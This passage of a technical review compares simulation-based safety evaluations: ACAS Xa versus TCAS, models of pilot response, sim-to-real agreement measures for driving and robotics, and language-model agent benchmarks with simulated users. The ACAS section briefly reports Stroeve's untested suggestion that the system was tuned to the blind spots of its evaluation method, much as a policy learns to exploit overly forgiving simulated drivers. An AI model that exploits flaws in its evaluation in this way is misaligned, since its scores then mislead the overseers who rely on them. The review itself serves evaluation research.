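When all pilots followed their advisories, ACAS Xa was 16% to 24% safer than TCAS, depending on whether the other aircraft broadcast its position. When one pilot ignored the advisories, ACAS Xa was about 47% safer. It also gave about 60% fewer resolution advisories.

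TCAS did better than ACAS Xa in some respects. It was more effective between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft had a collision avoidance system, although this difference was an order of magnitude smaller than the overall benefit of ACAS Xa. ACAS Xa gave an advisory in only 85% of very close encounters, compared with 97% for TCAS. In the encounters where ACAS Xa gave no advisory, the aircraft approached each other very slowly, and EUROCONTROL found no resulting loss of safety. ACAS Xa also caused more vertical deviations of over 300 feet and more often gave a resolution advisory without a traffic alert at least five seconds earlier. Overall, EUROCONTROL judged ACAS Xa acceptable for European operations.

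Thirty billion hours of traffic makes the sampling error small, but the pilots in this study either followed the standard model or did not respond. The study therefore provides little evidence about pilots who respond late or weakly, or who change their minds.

### Simulating sensor errors and pilots at random

Stroeve, Blom and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling and simulation of intrinsic uncertainties in validation of collision avoidance systems*, built an agent-based model in which instruments have random errors and pilots vary in how they respond. They found that these uncertainties affected the tails of the miss-distance distribution and the probability of a near collision. Their simulator, CAVEAT, can also run without randomness, and EUROCONTROL used it to study ACAS Xa.

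*What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stroeve, 2023) used CAVEAT to compare this approach with the conventional one. The main tests used four sets of 50,000 encounters, all of which would have ended in a near collision without a collision avoidance system. In one set both aircraft flew straight, and in the others they turned, changed their vertical speed or did both. Stroeve simulated each encounter 20 times with new random errors, for a million runs per set.

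The conventional method simulates each encounter once with perfect altimeters and adds the altimeter errors afterwards. Suppose that the aircraft pass d feet apart vertically in the simulation and within 500 feet horizontally. If the difference between their altimeter errors is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the probability of a near collision is

$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{100-d}{\sigma}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{-100-d}{\sigma}\right)$$

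where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In Stroeve's encounters, σ is about 76 feet. A pass at 300 feet therefore counts as 0.4% of a near collision, and a pass at 1,000 feet counts as practically nothing.

But a wrong altitude can also change the advice. In one of Stroeve's encounters, only one pilot followed the advisories. With one set of sensor errors, TCAS advised that pilot to level off and then climb, and the aircraft passed 1,380 feet apart. With another set, it advised the pilot to keep descending and then descend faster, and they passed 53 feet apart. A correction of a few dozen feet after the simulation cannot reproduce that difference. Over 20 runs, this encounter produced 13 near collisions with TCAS and 5 with ACAS Xa.

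The table gives near collisions per 100,000 encounters, using the same distribution of altimeter errors for both methods and pilots who always followed the standard model:

| Aircraft paths | System | Errors simulated in flight | Errors added afterwards | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns | TCAS | 207 | 196 | −5% |
| Turns | ACAS Xa | 6.6 | 4.0 | −39% |
| Vertical speed changes | TCAS | 176 | 163 | −7% |
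| Vertical speed changes | ACAS Xa | 159 | 132 | −17% |
| Both | TCAS | 386 | 365 | −5% |
| Both | ACAS Xa | 404 | 366 | −9% |

The conventional estimates were too low in all these cases, and the gap was always larger for ACAS Xa. Stroeve's confidence intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat all the runs as independent even though each encounter appears 20 times. For example, the 39% difference is based on 66 near collisions in a million runs, and as few as four encounters could have produced them all.

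Stroeve suggests that the designers of ACAS Xa may have tuned its penalties using results from the conventional method. The system could then have adapted to that method's blind spots, much as a driving policy can learn to rely on simulated drivers who always yield. Stroeve did not test this explanation, but it is still a good reason to base a system's approval on different simulations from those used to develop it, as Stroeve recommends.

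### When pilots do not follow the advice

The simulated pilots mattered more than the altimeters. The next table gives near collisions per 10,000 encounters, with all the sensor errors included. It compares the easiest set of encounters with the hardest, in which aircraft both turned and changed their vertical speed:

| Pilots | Straight: TCAS | Straight: ACAS Xa | Hardest: TCAS | Hardest: ACAS Xa |
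|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both respond, standard timing | 0.01 | 0 | 39 | 34 |
| Both respond, variable timing | 0.2 | 0 | 46 | 49 |
| Each responds with probability 90%, may reconsider | 12 | 14 | 76 | 95 |
| Each responds with probability 90%, never reconsiders | 111 | 103 | 195 | 211 |
| One responds, the other never does | 48 | 22 | 333 | 398 |

With standard pilots, replacing TCAS with ACAS Xa prevents 5 near collisions per 10,000 of the hardest encounters. If the modelled pilots instead ignore 10% of first advisories and never reconsider, there are more than 150 additional near collisions per 10,000. ACAS Xa outperforms TCAS in these encounters only with the standard pilots.

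Conventional studies handle missing responses with a weighted average. If pilots respond with probability R, the estimate is

$$P_R = R\,P_{\text{both respond}} + (1-R)\,P_{\text{one responds}}$$

For straight encounters with TCAS and R at 90%, the formula gives 4.8 near collisions per 10,000 encounters, compared with 111 for simulated pilots who never reconsider. The formula leaves out encounters in which neither pilot responds. If each pilot independently ignores the advice 10% of the time, this happens in 1% of encounters. All of these end in a near collision, accounting for 100 of the 111. If the pilots can reconsider, the simulated total falls to 12, so the result depends heavily on what a pilot does after ignoring the first advisory.

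Stroeve draws no final conclusion about which system is better. The study used a development version of ACAS Xa without broadcast position data, and its encounters did not represent any real airspace. They all took place at about 12,000 feet, within the altitude band where EUROCONTROL also found TCAS more effective. The two studies may agree better than they seem to, because straight flight is far more common than combined turns and vertical changes. In Stroeve's straight encounters, when one pilot didn't respond, ACAS Xa had 53% fewer near collisions than TCAS, close to EUROCONTROL's overall figure of 47%.

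### Estimating pilot responses from radar

A 90% response rate may be too optimistic. *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories* (Londner and Moss, 2017) examined 80,955 American encounters in which the first advisory was to climb or descend. Pilots were counted as responding if the aircraft reached at least 400 feet per minute in the advised direction within 15 seconds. By this definition, they responded in 56% of the encounters.

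Pilot compliance varied widely between situations. Pilots followed 77% of advisories to descend but only 44% of advisories to climb. When the advice went against the aircraft's current climb or descent, they followed it 29% of the time, and only 7% of the time if they were also approaching parallel runways. Pilots on these approaches can often see the other aircraft, and climbing means abandoning the landing.

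Londner and Moss fitted a Bayesian network, a set of linked probability tables, to these recordings. It gives a probability of response based on five features: whether the advice reverses the aircraft's vertical motion, whether the aircraft are approaching parallel runways, whether the advice is to climb or descend, the distance between the aircraft, and the vertical speed. They then simulated almost four million encounters with four pilot models:

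- Pilots always respond.
- Pilots respond with probability 86% in every encounter.
- Pilots respond with probability 66% if the first advisory that requires a change is to climb or descend, and always respond otherwise.
- The network gives a separate probability for each of these climb and descend encounters, and pilots always respond otherwise.

The risk ratio rose with each model, although the last three have about the same average response rate. This is because pilots were less likely to respond in the encounters where the risk was highest. Suppose, for example, that half of all encounters have a 1% risk of a near collision without a response, the other half have a 9% risk, and a response removes the risk. If pilots respond 90% of the time in the safer half and 50% in the more dangerous half, the remaining risk is 2.3%. A model that uses the average response rate of 70% everywhere gives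 1.5%.

However, most of the recorded encounters were fairly safe, and Londner and Moss point out that ignoring an advisory does not necessarily compromise safety. A pilot who ignores an unnecessary advisory while the other aircraft is in plain view might obey at once on a real collision course. The network applies response rates from fairly safe encounters to dangerous ones, so it may overstate the risk. Other data also give higher response rates. Stroeve cites a survey of 3,800 pilots suggesting that they fail to follow about 11% of advisories, although pilots may remember complying more often than they did.

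### What a risk ratio leaves out

A risk ratio compares the probabilities of one rare, bad event, so it is more informative about tail risk than an average miss distance, which a few very wide passes can raise. But it treats every near collision alike, whether the aircraft touch or pass 90 feet apart. CVaR would not help, because each encounter is scored only as pass or fail. Measuring severity in the tail would require the distances themselves or, better, the probability of an actual collision at each distance.

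The ratio also doesn't measure how often near collisions happen, because that depends on how many there would be without the system. With both aircraft following TCAS advice, the American model had a lower risk ratio than the European one, 1.59% against 2.0%. However, encounters were about seven times as frequent in the American model. Multiplying the encounter rate, the probability of a near collision without TCAS and the risk ratio gives about 0.8 near collisions per million flight hours in the American model, about six times the 0.13 in the European one.

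Nor does the total distinguish near collisions that the system failed to prevent from those that its advice caused. Espindle and colleagues report the two parts separately for version 7.1:

| Other pilot | Not prevented | Caused by TCAS | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows advisories | 1.28% | 0.31% | 1.59% |
| Ignores advisories | 5.34% | 4.27% | 9.61% |

When the other pilot doesn't respond, almost half of the near collisions that still occur with TCAS would not have happened without it. The risk ratio includes these near collisions only because the sample also contains encounters that would have ended safely without TCAS. A study restricted to aircraft on a collision course would miss them.

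Stroeve tested this with additional encounters in which the aircraft would have passed 110 to 500 feet apart vertically. When both aircraft turned and changed their vertical speed, TCAS caused 34 near collisions per 100,000 encounters and ACAS Xa caused 49. In the corresponding set of encounters on a collision course, TCAS failed to prevent 393 and ACAS Xa failed to prevent 343. Based on the unrounded figures, ACAS Xa has fewer near collisions overall only if there are fewer than about 3.4 of these close passes for every encounter on a collision course. The comparison therefore depends on the mix of encounters, and neither set represents a real airspace, so these results don't establish which system is safer.

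The risk ratio does not count unneeded alerts. A system could achieve a good ratio by giving advice whenever another aircraft came near, but pilots would soon lose trust in it. Safety studies therefore also report the number of advisories, reversals and large changes of altitude. Fewer false alarms could improve the risk ratio by making pilots more willing to follow the remaining advice. A simulation with a fixed pilot response rate leaves out this possible advantage of ACAS Xa.

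### Flight tests and monitoring

Simulation is one part of the approval process that Katz and colleagues describe. Committees of regulators, manufacturers, aircraft operators and unions discuss the results and agree on a performance standard, and other organisations often evaluate the system independently. Manufacturers must then show that their equipment meets the standard and is safe to install on a particular type of aircraft. Developers may also look for individual weaknesses, for instance with the adaptive stress tests described earlier.

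Flight tests check the simulator. During the development of ACAS Xa, the team flew 279 scripted encounters, always keeping the aircraft safely apart. They used the recordings to update and validate their simulation tools and found several problems to correct. These flights could not replace simulation for measuring rare failures. Even if they had been a random sample of real conflicts, by the 3/n rule 279 encounters without a failure would only have shown that the failure rate was below about 1.1%. In a later test, airline pilots used ACAS Xa for nine months in normal operations across the United States, which led to changes in its traffic alerts and tracking software.

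Monitoring continues after approval. Whenever TCAS or ACAS X issues a resolution advisory, it also transmits a report that ground receivers can record. Researchers discovered the reversal problem in TCAS 7.0 through modelling in 2000, and monitoring between 2001 and 2005 showed that it occurred in real traffic. Londner and Moss based their pilot model on the same kind of recordings, so monitoring can also improve the simulated pilots in later safety studies.

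EUROCONTROL recommended monitoring ACAS Xa in service, partly because its encounter model did not explicitly include future changes in air traffic. It also recommended using training material to tell pilots that some very close encounters will not produce a resolution advisory, and that a timely traffic alert does not always come first.

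## Comparisons with reality: whether simulated scores predict real ones

In aviation, flight tests and monitoring partly check the accuracy of simulators. Researchers in driving and robotics use other checks, which vary greatly in strength. The weakest is to compare simulated drivers with recorded ones. Stronger checks involve testing the same policy in simulation and in reality, or comparing a prediction with what happened after deployment. Most published comparisons look only at averages, so they provide little evidence about CVaR.

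### Resemblance to recorded traffic

The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge is a public contest for simulated road users, run by the self-driving car company Waymo. The contest page, Waymo's *Sim Agents*, describes the scoring, which in outline works like this:

1. The entrant receives a map and one second of recorded movement for the cars, cyclists and pedestrians in a scene.
2. The entrant's model simulates 32 versions of the next eight seconds.
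3. For each road user, the scoring program calculates ten features. Four describe motion, such as speed and acceleration. Three describe interaction, such as collisions and the distance to the nearest object. Three describe use of the map, such as leaving the road or running a red light.
4. The program builds a histogram of each feature from the simulated versions and looks up the probability of the recorded value.
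5. A weighted average of these probabilities gives the realism score.

The contest needs many simulated versions because each recording shows only one way the scene could have continued. If a quarter of the simulated speeds fall into the same histogram bar as the recorded speed, that speed has a probability of 25%.

Lu, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents*, list scores from the 2025 version of the contest, including one for their own model, CNeVA:

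| Simulated road users | Realism score |
|---|---|
| Constant speed and direction | 0.3985 |
| CNeVA | 0.7145 |
| VBD | 0.7200 |
| TrajTok | 0.7852 |
| SMART-R1 | 0.7855 |
| The recording itself | 0.8330 |

Even the recording scores below 1, because its values spread over several histogram bars. The recording's score comes from a 2024 paper, so the gap between the best models and this ceiling is approximate. SUMO, a widely used traffic simulator with hand-written rules, scored 0.653 on the 2024 version, according to *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025).

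A higher score doesn't always mean better driving. Cornelisse notes in *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy* that collisions and departures from the road each make up 25% of the score. She copied recorded trajectories 32 times and added artificial collisions. One collision in every copy lowered the score from 0.82 to 0.57, but many collisions in a single copy hardly changed it, because the program only registers whether a copy contains a collision.

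The recordings also contain errors. In 5,000 scenes, Cornelisse found a collision in 4.2% of the recorded trajectories and a departure from the road in 16.3%. She thinks nearly all of these collisions are labelling errors, since the data show ordinary driving. A hypothetical driver who copied the recordings but never collided or left the road would score only 0.72, which would have ranked 35th out of 36 on the leaderboard.

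Other results show the same conflict between realism and safety. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), a version of SMART had the highest realism score, 0.755, although it collided more often and completed fewer tasks than the self-play agents. In *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) used hand-written safety rules to guide another model's choices. Its collision rate fell from 4.7% to 4.2%, but its realism score also fell slightly, from 0.7647 to 0.7611. Developers who train agents directly on the realism score, as in *RLFTSim* (2026), risk teaching them to reproduce the score's errors.

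For tail risk, a more serious problem is that the score can be higher when simulated drivers are too predictable. Cornelisse describes the score as an average of probabilities, not of their logarithms. Suppose that 96% of real drivers yield to a forced merge and 4% press on, and that a single yes-or-no feature distinguishes the two. A simulator with the correct 96% then has an average score of 0.96² + 0.04² = 0.923. A simulator in which everyone yields scores higher, at 0.96, although it lacks the drivers who give the forced merge its 5% CVaR of −70. Averaging logarithms would prevent this, because a simulator would be penalised very heavily for ruling out something that then happens.

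The contest also doesn't test how simulated road users react to an unusual manoeuvre. Entrants have to simulate the self-driving car separately from the other road users, so that new driving software could take its place. But the contest also scores this car on how closely it matches the recording, so the other road users mostly respond to a car that drives much as the recorded one did. If an evaluated policy stops without warning in a roundabout, no recording shows what the driver behind would have done. In the nuPlan substitution experiments, two kinds of learned traffic had better realism scores than IDM but produced different rankings of the same planners.

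Wang and colleagues describe another reason for wrong reactions. A recorded driver may brake for an obstacle that the recording car's sensors could not detect. In the recording, the driver stops for no apparent reason, and a model trained on it may learn to do the same. Such a stop looks realistic in the statistics, but in a simulation it can cause a collision that has nothing to do with the evaluated policy.

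### Three measures of agreement

A paired trial runs the same policy in the same situation both in simulation and in reality. To compare policies, researchers pair each policy's average simulated score x with its average real score y. The correlation measures how closely these pairs follow a rising straight line:

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2 \sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}}$$

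Here ρ stands for correlation, not for the other agents' rule or a risk measure. It runs from −1 to 1. Rank correlation uses the same formula with each policy's rank in place of its score. Mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) measures how serious the ranking errors are. For every policy, the evaluator finds all the others that simulation and reality order differently, takes the largest real difference among them, and averages these maxima over the m policies:

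$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_{j}\,|y_i-y_j|\;\mathbb{1}\big[\text{the two orders of } i \text{ and } j \text{ differ}\big]$$

An invented example with three policies shows the difference:

| | Policy F | Policy G | Policy H | Correlation | Rank correlation | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real success rate | 80% | 42% | 40% | | | |
| Simulator 1 | 75% | 30% | 35% | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.013 |
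| Simulator 2 | 50% | 60% | 30% | 0.23 | 0.5 | 0.253 |

Each simulator swaps one pair of policies that are adjacent in the real ranking, so the rank correlations are equal. But the two policies simulator 1 swaps are almost equally good, while simulator 2 would lead a developer to choose G over F, even though G's real success rate is 38 percentage points lower.

Rank correlation therefore suits a developer who needs the whole order, for instance to decide which policies to test first. MMRV is more useful for choosing between policies, because it reflects how much real performance a wrong choice could lose. Linear correlation matters for predicting a new policy's real score from its simulated one, using a line fitted to earlier policies. None of the three is enough for accepting a policy on its simulated score. If every policy scores 30 points lower in reality than in simulation, both correlations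 are still 1 and the MMRV is still 0, which are perfect results.

Most studies that report these measures test robot arms, usually with no other agents present, so they are useful here mainly for their method. Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *SimFoundry*, found an average correlation of 0.911 and an MMRV of 0.018 across seven tasks and five types of policy. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three simulators with 1,115 real trials of five policies:

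| Simulator | Rank correlation | Correlation | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|
| REALM | 0.700 | 0.785 | 0.030 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.575 | 0.725 | 0.060 |
| SIMPLER | 0.400 | 0.402 | 0.128 |

These are averages over different kinds of disturbance, such as altered lighting or instructions. VLA-Arena's rank correlation was 1 when the instructions changed but 0 when the scene's appearance changed. With only five policies, chance also has a large effect. Ranking them at random would give a correlation of at least 0.7 about 12% of the time.

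The same study checked whether the policies failed for the same reasons in simulation as in reality. In reality, unfamiliar objects caused the most failures, followed by altered layouts. REALM reproduced this pattern, but in VLA-Arena altered layouts caused the most failures. Driving researchers could use this check to find out, for example, whether a policy that struggles with merges on real roads also struggles with them in simulation.

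A high correlation is also only as informative as the reference scores. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) tested 83 driving planners with an evaluation method that needs less computation. The method's scores had a squared correlation of 0.8 with the reference scores, compared with 0.7 for the best earlier method. But the reference scores came from simulations in nuPlan, so the result measures agreement between two simulations.

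### Sim2Val: adding simulations to a few real tests

When simulated and real scores correlate across individual episodes, an evaluator can estimate a single policy's real average from fewer real tests. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does this with control variates, a standard statistical method that uses a related quantity to correct an estimate.

Suppose n situations have both a real result Y and a simulated result Z, and k further situations have only a simulated result Z′. All n + k situations must come from the same distribution. The estimate of the real mean is

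$$\hat\mu = \bar Y + b\,(\bar Z' - \bar Z)$$

where the bars denote averages and b is a coefficient still to be chosen. If a policy averages 7.2 in 100 real trips, 8.0 in the simulated versions of those trips and 9.0 in 900 other simulated trips, the real trips were probably harder than usual. With b = 0.8, the estimate rises to 7.2 + 0.8 × (9.0 − 8.0) = 8.0. The simulator may be too optimistic on average, because adding the same amount to every simulated result leaves the difference unchanged.

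For a fixed b, the two simulated averages have the same expected value, so the correction adds no bias. To find the best b, write σ_Y² and σ_Z² for the variances and c for the covariance of Y and Z. The paired and unpaired runs are independent, so

$$\text{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\sigma_Y^2 - 2bc + b^2\sigma_Z^2}{n} + \frac{b^2\sigma_Z^2}{k}$$

Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives

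$$b = \frac{k}{n+k}\cdot\frac{c}{\sigma_Z^2}$$

Inserting this value and using ρ² = c²/(σ_Y²σ_Z²) leaves

$$\text{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\sigma_Y^2}{n}\left(1 - \rho^2\,\frac{k}{n+k}\right)$$

The first factor is the variance with real tests alone. With ρ² = 0.57, n = 100 and k = 900, the second factor is 1 − 0.57 × 0.9 = 0.487, so adding the simulations roughly halves the variance and makes 100 real tests as precise as about 205 without simulations. The second factor cannot fall below 1 − ρ², even with unlimited simulations, so at a correlation of 0.3 they can reduce the variance by at most 9%.

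Luo and colleagues applied this to real drives and to simulated reconstructions of the same scenes, with the same driving policy in both:

| Measured average | Paired runs | Extra simulations | Fall in variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest distance to a vehicle, intersections | 138 | 781 | 82.9% |
| Closest distance to a vehicle, curvy roads | 75 | 423 | 69.5% |
| Distance from lane centre, intersections | 138 | 781 | 81.7% |

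Without simulation, the evaluator would have needed 807 real tests to make the first measurement as precise as it was with 138 real tests paired with simulated ones. Luo and colleagues also report a 74.3% reduction for lane position on curvy roads, but the variances printed beside that figure imply a reduction of more than 90%.

The correlations were all above 0.9, and the correlation for the closest distance at intersections was 0.995. They are probably so high because the simulator rebuilt the scenes from recordings of the same policy. If the simulated car follows nearly the same path as the real one, it passes the other cars at nearly the same distance, whether or not those cars can react realistically. A new policy that drove differently could have a much lower correlation.

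Luo and colleagues also tested a four-legged robot, whose simulated and real errors had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding 400 simulations to 200 paired tests reduced the variance by 0.3%. They then used 50 of the pairs to train a function that predicted the real error from the simulated one and the robot's commanded speed. This raised the correlation to 0.62, and they calculated that 145 pairs would then be as informative as 200 real tests. Including the 50 training pairs, that is 195 real tests, a saving of only five.

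### SureSim: when simulation adds nothing

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) developed a related method, SureSim, in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*. It averages all the simulated results, then adds the average difference between the real and simulated results of the pairs. This amounts to a correction with a fixed coefficient instead of the best one, but its confidence interval is valid for any sample size, as long as the scores have known limits and the situations come from the same distribution.

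Control-variate intervals lack this guarantee because they rely on estimated variances. Badithela and colleagues tested these intervals by treating one simulator as reality and another as its simulation. They found that the intervals could contain the true mean less often than claimed, and that this problem could worsen with more simulations.

SureSim saved a moderate number of tests on a real robot arm. Badithela and colleagues combined 60 paired results with up to 700 additional simulations for one policy and about 2,100 for another. Scores ranged from 0 for not grasping an object to 1 for putting it in the right place.

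| Policy and starting positions | Correlation | Real tests saved |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy, five positions | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| π₀, four positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| π₀, three positions | −0.05 | None |

For the first policy, the width of the 90% confidence interval fell from 0.187 to 0.16. In the third case, no version of SureSim gave a narrower interval than the real tests alone, however many simulations Badithela and colleagues added.

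The last two rows differ only in that one omits a difficult starting position. The robot did worse from that position in both simulation and reality, which accounted for much of the correlation. From the other three positions it usually succeeded, and the simulator could not predict which attempts would fail. Similarly, a driving simulator could have a high correlation over a mixture of empty roads and busy junctions but fail to predict which junctions lead to crashes.

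The fixed coefficient also makes SureSim more sensitive to low correlation than Sim2Val is. If real and simulated scores have the same variance, the variance of their difference is 2(1 − ρ) times the variance of either score. With very many simulations, SureSim therefore has lower variance than the real-only estimate only when ρ exceeds 0.5.

### Estimating the tail from logged decisions

Off-policy risk assessment uses a log of real decisions made by an old policy to estimate how a new policy would perform. It needs no simulated agents because the log already contains real people's responses. *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) develops the method for single decisions, such as choosing a treatment for a patient. The method estimates the whole distribution of rewards, so CVaR can be calculated from it.

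Each logged decision has a situation x, an action a and a reward r. The method gives it the weight

$$w_i = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_i \mid x_i)}$$

and estimates the probability of a reward at or below t as

$$\hat F(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\mathbb{1}[r_i \le t]$$

This is importance sampling with the old policy as the proposal. Suppose the old policy forced 10% of its merges and waited in the other 90%, while a new one would force half. In a log of 1,000 merges, each of the 100 forced merges has a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each of the others has a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. If four forced merges crashed, the new policy's estimated crash probability is 4 × 5/1,000 = 2%. With the returns used earlier, −90 for a crash and 8 for waiting, the new policy's estimated 5% CVaR is (0.02 × −90 + 0.03 × 8)/0.05 = −31.2. This estimate is very uncertain because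 it depends on only four crashes.

If the old policy never forced a merge, the log contains no forced merges to reweight. The 1,000 logged decisions then have a weight of 0.5 each, and the weights add up to only 500, which at least shows that half of the new policy's decisions are missing. A common variant divides each weight by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1. This would hide the gap and give the new policy a CVaR of 8, as if it always waited.

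Huang and colleagues prove an error bound that grows with the largest possible weight. For CVaR, the bound is also proportional to the range of rewards divided by the tail level. With a largest weight of 5 and a million logged decisions, their simpler bound guarantees, at 95% confidence, only that the error in the estimated 5% CVaR is at most about 59% of the reward range. Actual errors can be much smaller, but the bound doesn't guarantee that.

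They also describe a doubly robust version, which starts from the prediction of a model, such as a simulator, and corrects it using the reweighted log. This usually reduces the random error, but where the log contains no similar action, the prediction isn't corrected and the estimate depends entirely on the simulator.

Long episodes are harder still because the weights multiply. In the merging example, the average squared weight is 2.8 for one decision and about 27,000 for ten. The method assumes people respond to an action as they did in the log, so the Lucas critique applies here too.

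### Predictions compared with deployment

The most convincing evidence would come from predicting a policy's crash rate in simulation and then comparing it with the same policy's record on public roads. None of the driving studies discussed so far makes this comparison, although developers may have made it elsewhere. The closest result comes from the environment used to test Autoware, where simulated human crash rates matched recorded ones, but this is not a prediction for an automated car. Aviation researchers have checked their simulated pilots in a similar way, using radar recordings to see how often real pilots follow TCAS advice.

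The gap also exists outside driving. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) surveys AI systems that write programs for robots and other physical equipment. It concludes that reports in this field rarely state how simulated results relate to real ones.

A useful comparison would need a prediction published in advance, the same definition of a crash, a similar mix of roads, and a very large number of miles. If a simulator predicts one crash per million miles, anything from 4 to 17 crashes in 10 million miles is consistent with the prediction at the 95% level, so a true rate of half or one and a half times the prediction would usually go unnoticed. The developer may also update the software several times during those miles, so the record would cover a mixture of policies.

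### Why agreement on averages says little about the tail

Suppose ordinary trips have returns with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10, and a simulator reproduces each of them exactly. In reality, one trip in 1,000 also has a crash that lowers its return by 90, but the simulator has no crashes. The simulated and real means differ by only 0.09, and the correlation between paired trips is 0.96. Yet the 0.1% CVaR is about −34 in simulation and −90 in reality. A study with 1,000 pairs would have a 37% chance of containing no crash, in which case the simulated and real returns would match exactly.

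A small test can also miss more frequent failures. With the forgiving simulated drivers from the first example, policy A crashed in 0.5% of simulated trips but 2% of real ones. To reject the simulated rate at the usual 5% level, an evaluator would need at least three crashes in 100 real trips. At the true rate of 2%, 100 trips produce three or more crashes only 32% of the time.

Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method covers only averages and suggest extending it to CVaR. This could be done by replacing each result with its shortfall below a fixed threshold, since CVaR depends on the average shortfall. How much simulation lowers the variance would then depend on the correlation between real and simulated shortfalls. Suppose policy A crashes in 2% of trips in both reality and simulation, and half of the real crashes also occur in the simulated version of the same trip. The correlation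 is then 0.49, and even unlimited simulation would lower the variance by only 24%.

A simulator can be accurate even if its crashes correlate poorly with real crashes trip by trip. If every trip has the same 2% chance of a crash, a perfect simulator with its own random draws will produce crashes on different trips from the real ones, and the correlation will be 0. Repeating each simulated trip many times gives an estimate of its crash probability instead of a single outcome. For each real starting position, Badithela and colleagues similarly average 20 simulated attempts from slightly different positions. But repetition raises the correlation only if some trips are more dangerous than others and the simulator gives those trips higher crash probabilities.

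Evaluators can obtain more informative pairs of simulated and real results by repeating situations that went badly in simulation on a test track, and weighting the results to correct for this selection. This would show whether the predicted failures are real. Failures that the simulator misses would be as rare in the data as before, because they would still appear only among real trips chosen for other reasons.

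## Tests of language-model agents with simulated users and tools

Researchers who test language-model agents can compare simulated and human users more directly than driving researchers can compare simulated and real traffic, because a person can easily replace the simulated user while the agent, task and scoring stay the same. Most scores in these agent tests are success rates. The methods aimed at rare, severe failures come from separate work, which so far has mostly tested those methods without simulated users.

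### How a test works

The evaluated policy is a language-model agent, a language model that can use software tools as well as write messages. A second model plays the user. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, describe a widely used example, τ-bench, which has 115 customer-service tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. A test goes like this:

1. The user model receives a written role, such as a customer who wants to return two items from an order.
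2. The agent receives the company's rules and tools for looking up and changing orders.
3. The two models exchange messages, and the agent's tool calls read or change an imitation database.
4. At the end, a program compares the database with the one correct final state and searches the agent's messages for any information the customer needed.
5. The agent scores 1 if it passes both checks and 0 otherwise.

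In a newer version, τ²-bench, the user can also act on the shared environment. According to *UserProxyBench* (2026), a simulated customer that reveals information too early, invents facts or stops too soon can spoil a test, because the agent no longer faces the intended task even though the program calculates the score in the same way.

Some tests imitate the tools with a language model too. Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026) tested customer-service agents at the bank Nubank this way in *Screen Before You Serve*. Their simulator intercepts each tool call and makes up a plausible answer, which must be consistent with earlier calls. For example, if the agent looks up an address twice, it must get the same address unless someone changed it in between. This protects real accounts, but it can't reveal faults in the bank's own software. Another language model then answers yes-or-no questions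 about each conversation, such as whether the agent failed to reissue a card.

### Returns and severe losses

The agents in the studies below fail far more than 5% of the time, so with pass-or-fail scores their 5% CVaRs are all 0. τ-bench also has a measure called pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all k independent attempts at a task. An agent with a 90% success rate on every task has a pass^8 of only 43%. The pass^k measure reflects consistency, but it counts all failures equally.

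A tail measure needs a return that reflects how bad each failure is. Suppose that an agent loses 5 points for a needless transfer to a human employee and 50 for refunding the wrong person. Agent X makes a needless transfer in 30% of conversations. Agent Y makes one in 19% and refunds the wrong person in 1%.

| Agent | Success rate | Mean return | 5% CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 70% | −1.5 | −5 |
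| Y | 80% | −1.45 | −14 |

Y has the better success rate and mean return, but X has the better CVaR. To calculate such returns, the scoring program must check how the agent used its tools, because a customer may never learn that the agent disclosed their data or paid someone else.

Even the simple success score can be disputed. For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customers in all 165 τ-bench tasks and rate the results. The participants judged 70.6% of the conversations that scored 0 to be successful, and 33% of those that scored 1 to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some of this disagreement may arise because customers see only part of the outcome. A customer who gets a refund against company rules is probably satisfied, even though the final database is wrong. Later audits also found errors in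 the tasks and scoring of this version of τ-bench.

### Simulated users compared with people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues tested one agent, based on GPT-5.2, with people and with 31 simulated users. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models that simulated users, reaching 77.8%. The agent's failure rate was therefore 22.2% with the most favourable simulated user, compared with 36.4% with people.

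The simulated customers were easier to deal with. They tended to supply names, email addresses and order numbers at once, while people often gave only part of the information. The table compares the messages of GPT-4o as a user with those of people:

| Share of user messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
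| Switching to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

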